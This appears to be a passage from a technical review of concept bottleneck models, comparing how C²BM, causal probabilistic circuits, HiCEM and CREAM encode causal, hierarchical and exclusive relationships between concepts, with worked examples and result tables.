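C²BM can use a graph drawn by an expert. If there is none, De Felice and colleagues build one in two stages. A search algorithm first finds links that fit the concept labels. It leaves some links without a direction, because "heart failure causes fluid" and "fluid causes heart failure" can predict the same co-occurrence rates. A language model with access to relevant documents then judges each unclear link ten times, and its most frequent answer either sets the link's direction or deletes the link. This step removed the link between colour and parity in the coloured MNIST test.

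The team tested the method on five published networks whose true links are known. The table shows the number of wrong links in the graph. For an ordinary CBM, that number is based on a graph in which every concept is a direct cause of the label and unrelated to the other concepts.

| Network | True links | Ordinary CBM | Data only | Data and language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
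| Sachs (cell signalling) | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (weather) | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

The search removes most of the errors on four of the five networks. The language model helps a great deal on the Sachs network but hardly at all on the larger ones. All five networks have been public for decades, so the language model may have seen them in training. It could do worse on relationships that nobody has written about.

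A wrong graph doesn't necessarily reduce label accuracy, so high accuracy is no evidence that the graph is right. De Felice and colleagues found similar accuracy with the learnt graph and the true one, probably because the image-dependent weights can make up for a missing arrow. A wrong graph does cause errors when somebody corrects a concept. A missing arrow stops the correction from reaching a concept that it should change, and a reversed arrow sends it from the effect to the cause.

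Other causal models depend more visibly on the graph. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) also arranges concepts and label in a causal graph, but represents the concepts by vectors. The model can learn the graph or use a given one. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* compared both versions on pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, with an incomplete concept set. The model labelled 90.7 per cent of the pictures correctly with a given graph, but only 68.8 per cent when it had to learn the graph, and the second figure varied by about 15 points between runs. Concept accuracy also fell, from 98.8 to 90.1 per cent. On CelebA, the two versions were equally accurate. Neither was fast enough to run on the 112 concepts of CUB.

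### Causal circuits and unusual images

Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, use a given causal graph as a second opinion on the image. From the graph and the training labels, they build a circuit that can compute exactly how fixing one attribute changes the probabilities of the others. The circuit doesn't look at the image, so the model combines its answer with that of an ordinary concept network:

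q ∝ (network's probability)^(1−α) × (circuit's probability)^α.

Suppose the network gives "fluid in the lungs" a probability of 0.2, but the circuit gives it 0.8 once a doctor has set "heart failure" to present. With α = 0.5, the combined probability is 0.5. With α = 0.9, it is about 0.75.

On ordinary test data, this model performed about as well as a CEM, a stochastic CBM and C²BM. It was clearly better on images turned upside down, where the concept network was mostly wrong. It beat the next best model by 23 per cent after one correction on pairs of handwritten digits, and by 24 per cent after two corrections on CelebA. After corrections, it also did best on images with misleading colours and on images altered to make the network err.

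The test conditions favoured the model. For unusual images, Chen and Zhao set α to 0.9, which makes the circuit dominate, whereas on ordinary images an α of 0.3 worked best in three tests. In practice, someone would have to recognise that an image is unusual before choosing the setting. The graph was also better than usual, because the team generated the digit pairs from a known causal network. Chen and Zhao assume that the concepts are complete, so their results don't cover the cases where a CEM has its largest advantage. Still, the experiment shows that a model can use relationships learnt from the training labels when the image is unreliable.

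### Parent and child concepts

The hierarchical concept embedding model (HiCEM), which Hill and colleagues published in February 2026, is the closest successor to the CEM. It keeps the CEM's "on" and "off" vectors but builds them from the vectors of narrower concepts.

Hill and colleagues find these narrower concepts in the vectors of an ordinary CEM trained on broad ones, such as "contains vegetables". They split each broad concept's mixed vectors into two groups by whether the concept's score is above one half. They then train a sparse autoencoder on each group, a network that learns to rebuild every vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns. Each pattern is a candidate child concept, which is labelled 1 for an image if the pattern is active and 0 otherwise. Child concepts from the higher-scoring group, such as onions, can occur only when the parent is present, while those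 from the other group can occur only when it is absent.

The HiCEM then trains on the original labels and the new ones. It computes a vector and a score for each child, and the parent's "on" vector is the sum of the children's vectors weighted by their scores. If "onions" has a score of 0.9 and "carrots" 0.3, the "on" vector for "contains vegetables" is

0.9 × (onion vector) + 0.3 × (carrot vector).

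The parent's score is the average of two estimates. The first is the highest score among the children that require the parent, here 0.9. The second is 1 minus the highest score among the children that exclude it. If the highest score among the excluding children is 0.2, the second estimate is 0.8, and the parent's score is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. The parent's final vector mixes its "on" and "off" vectors in the usual way.

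This arrangement assumes that a parent is present only if one of its known children is. The parent's score may therefore be wrong for a kitchen that contains only leeks if no child represents leeks. If every child on both sides scores 0.1, the parent's score is ½(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5, unless training has also made the "onions" score respond to leeks.

A person can correct either level. Setting "onions" to present also sets "contains vegetables" to present, because onions are vegetables, but it sets all the other children of "contains vegetables" to 0. In a kitchen with both onions and carrots, correctly marking onions as present would therefore mark carrots as absent. Resetting the other children suits concepts that exclude each other, such as the possible values of a digit, better than ingredients that often appear together. Setting "onions" to absent changes only the score for onions.

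### How well the discovered concepts work

The method reduces labelling mainly by requiring labels only for the broad concepts. In most of the experiments, Hill and colleagues withheld labels for narrower concepts from training. They then used these labels to match each narrower concept to the pattern that predicted it best, kept the match if its AUC was above 0.7, and discarded all other patterns before training the HiCEM. The reported accuracy therefore describes only patterns that passed this test, which a user without the narrower labels couldn't run.

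The table compares the CEM with the HiCEM on five datasets. The first two columns give label accuracy in per cent. The last two give the average AUC for the discovered concepts, multiplied by 100, with and without the autoencoder's labels. PseudoKitchens is a set of computer-generated kitchens that the team made for this purpose.

| Dataset | CEM | HiCEM | Child AUC, with labels | Child AUC, without |
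|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of digits | 92 | 92 | 93 | 86 |
| Shapes | 89 | 87 | 93 | 88 |
| CUB | 76 | 74 | 85 | 81 |
| AwA2 | 98 | 98 | 88 | 73 |
| PseudoKitchens | 66 | 65 | 88 | 75 |

The autoencoder's labels clearly help, and label accuracy stays within two points of the CEM's. But the better child concepts don't come from the hierarchy itself, because an ordinary CEM given the same new labels in one flat list predicted them equally well. That CEM also reached 79 per cent label accuracy on CUB, against the HiCEM's 74.

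On CUB and PseudoKitchens, correcting child concepts improved label accuracy more in the HiCEM, which arranges concepts in a hierarchy, than in the flat CEM. Correcting the original broad concepts worked equally well in both models. Correcting some discovered concepts had no effect or made predictions slightly worse.

For ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the team had no narrower labels, so they named the patterns with a vision-language model and asked 20 people to judge them. In 68 per cent of answers, people accepted the name as an example of the parent concept or as the same thing, compared with 4 per cent for random words. They agreed that an image showed the named child concept in 55 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for random images. A user who relied on the names would often be misled, though some of the errors may come from the naming rather than the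 patterns.

The HiCEM has only two levels, and it links child concepts to their parents but doesn't link parents to each other. Correcting "grey wings" would still leave "grey tail" unchanged unless both had the same parent.

### Relationships drawn by a person

CREAM, the model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, takes its relationships from a graph that the designer supplies. The graph specifies which concepts may influence which others, and which concepts each class may use. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, "clothes" influences "tops", and "tops" is linked to the classes T-shirt, pullover and shirt. The model enforces the graph by setting the weights of all other connections to zero.

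CREAM also explicitly handles mutually exclusive concepts, unlike the other CBM variants in the paper. It applies a softmax to each group of such concepts, so the scores in the group add up to 1. Suppose the logits for a white, a black and a grey tail are 2, 1 and 0. A CEM, which scores each concept separately, would turn these into 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, as if the tail could have all three colours. CREAM's scores would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and raising one would lower the others.

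A correction can spread through CREAM in two steps. The model first computes the hidden number that would have produced the corrected score. It then runs forward again from this number, so correcting "clothes" also updates "tops" and, through it, the class. This requires each concept to have a single hidden number and a score that can lie between 0 and 1, because the hidden number can't be recovered from a hard 0 or 1.

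The paper's main comparison omits both this spreading step and CEMs. CREAM labelled 72.9 per cent of CUB birds correctly, against 73.8 for a scalar CBM and 70.6 for a stochastic CBM. Its concept accuracy was 86.8 per cent, well below the autoregressive model's 94.2. CREAM took about two and a half times as long to train as the scalar CBM, compared with nine times for the stochastic CBM and 14 times for the autoregressive model.

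The clearest benefit is less leakage. On the incomplete Fashion-MNIST set, a head given the true concepts is right 60 per cent of the time. With its extra unlabelled channel removed, CREAM reached 90.3 per cent when every class could use every concept and the concepts had separate scores, so about 30 points came from information that the concepts shouldn't carry. Adding the softmax groups cut accuracy to 67.6 per cent. Limiting each class to its own concepts cut it to about 57 per cent, with or without the softmax. The test can detect leakage only if it lifts accuracy above 60 per cent, so smaller amounts may remain.

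With its extra channel, CREAM reached 92.4 per cent on the same data. Corrections don't change this channel, so the designers switch it off at random during training to limit the model's reliance on it.

CREAM can't learn a link that its designer left out of the graph. A link in the graph only allows one concept to influence another, and training determines what that influence is. For example, the arrow from "clothes" to "tops" doesn't force the score for clothes to be high whenever the score for tops is high.

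### Which relationships each design can express

In the table, "learnt" means that the model can pick up the pattern from training data but doesn't guarantee it.

| Model | Co-occurrence | Exclusion | Kind of | Cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | No | No | No | No | None |
| Stochastic CBM | Pairs only | Approximate | Approximate | No | Labels |
| Autoregressive CBM | Learnt | Learnt | Learnt | No | Labels |
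| Energy-based CBM | Learnt | Learnt | Learnt | No | Labels |
| C²BM | Along arrows | No | No | Yes | Expert, or data and a language model |
| Causal circuit | Through the graph | Within an attribute | Learnt | Yes | Given graph and labels |
| HiCEM | No | When correcting children | Two levels | No | Patterns in a CEM |
| CREAM | Permitted links | Guaranteed | Permitted links | Permitted links | Designer |

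A stochastic CBM can make two beak shapes unlikely to occur together by giving them a negative covariance, but it can still sample both at once. The causal circuit avoids this by treating beak shape as one attribute with several possible values. The circuit could also learn from the labels that every rib fracture is a fracture, if the graph links the two.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* compares several of these designs by writing each as a square table of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever one concept may influence another. An ordinary CBM has ones only on the diagonal, which pairs each concept with itself. A stochastic CBM has a symmetric table, and C²BM has ones only on one side of the diagonal, because causes must come before effects. C²BM therefore couldn't use the paper's graph for CUB, in which the colours of different body parts influence each other in both directions.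 The table doesn't record what kind of influence a 1 stands for. It uses the same 1 for the link from "fracture" to "rib fracture" as for the link from "heart failure" to "fluid in the lungs", although only the first pair follows a rule without exceptions, that every rib fracture is a fracture.
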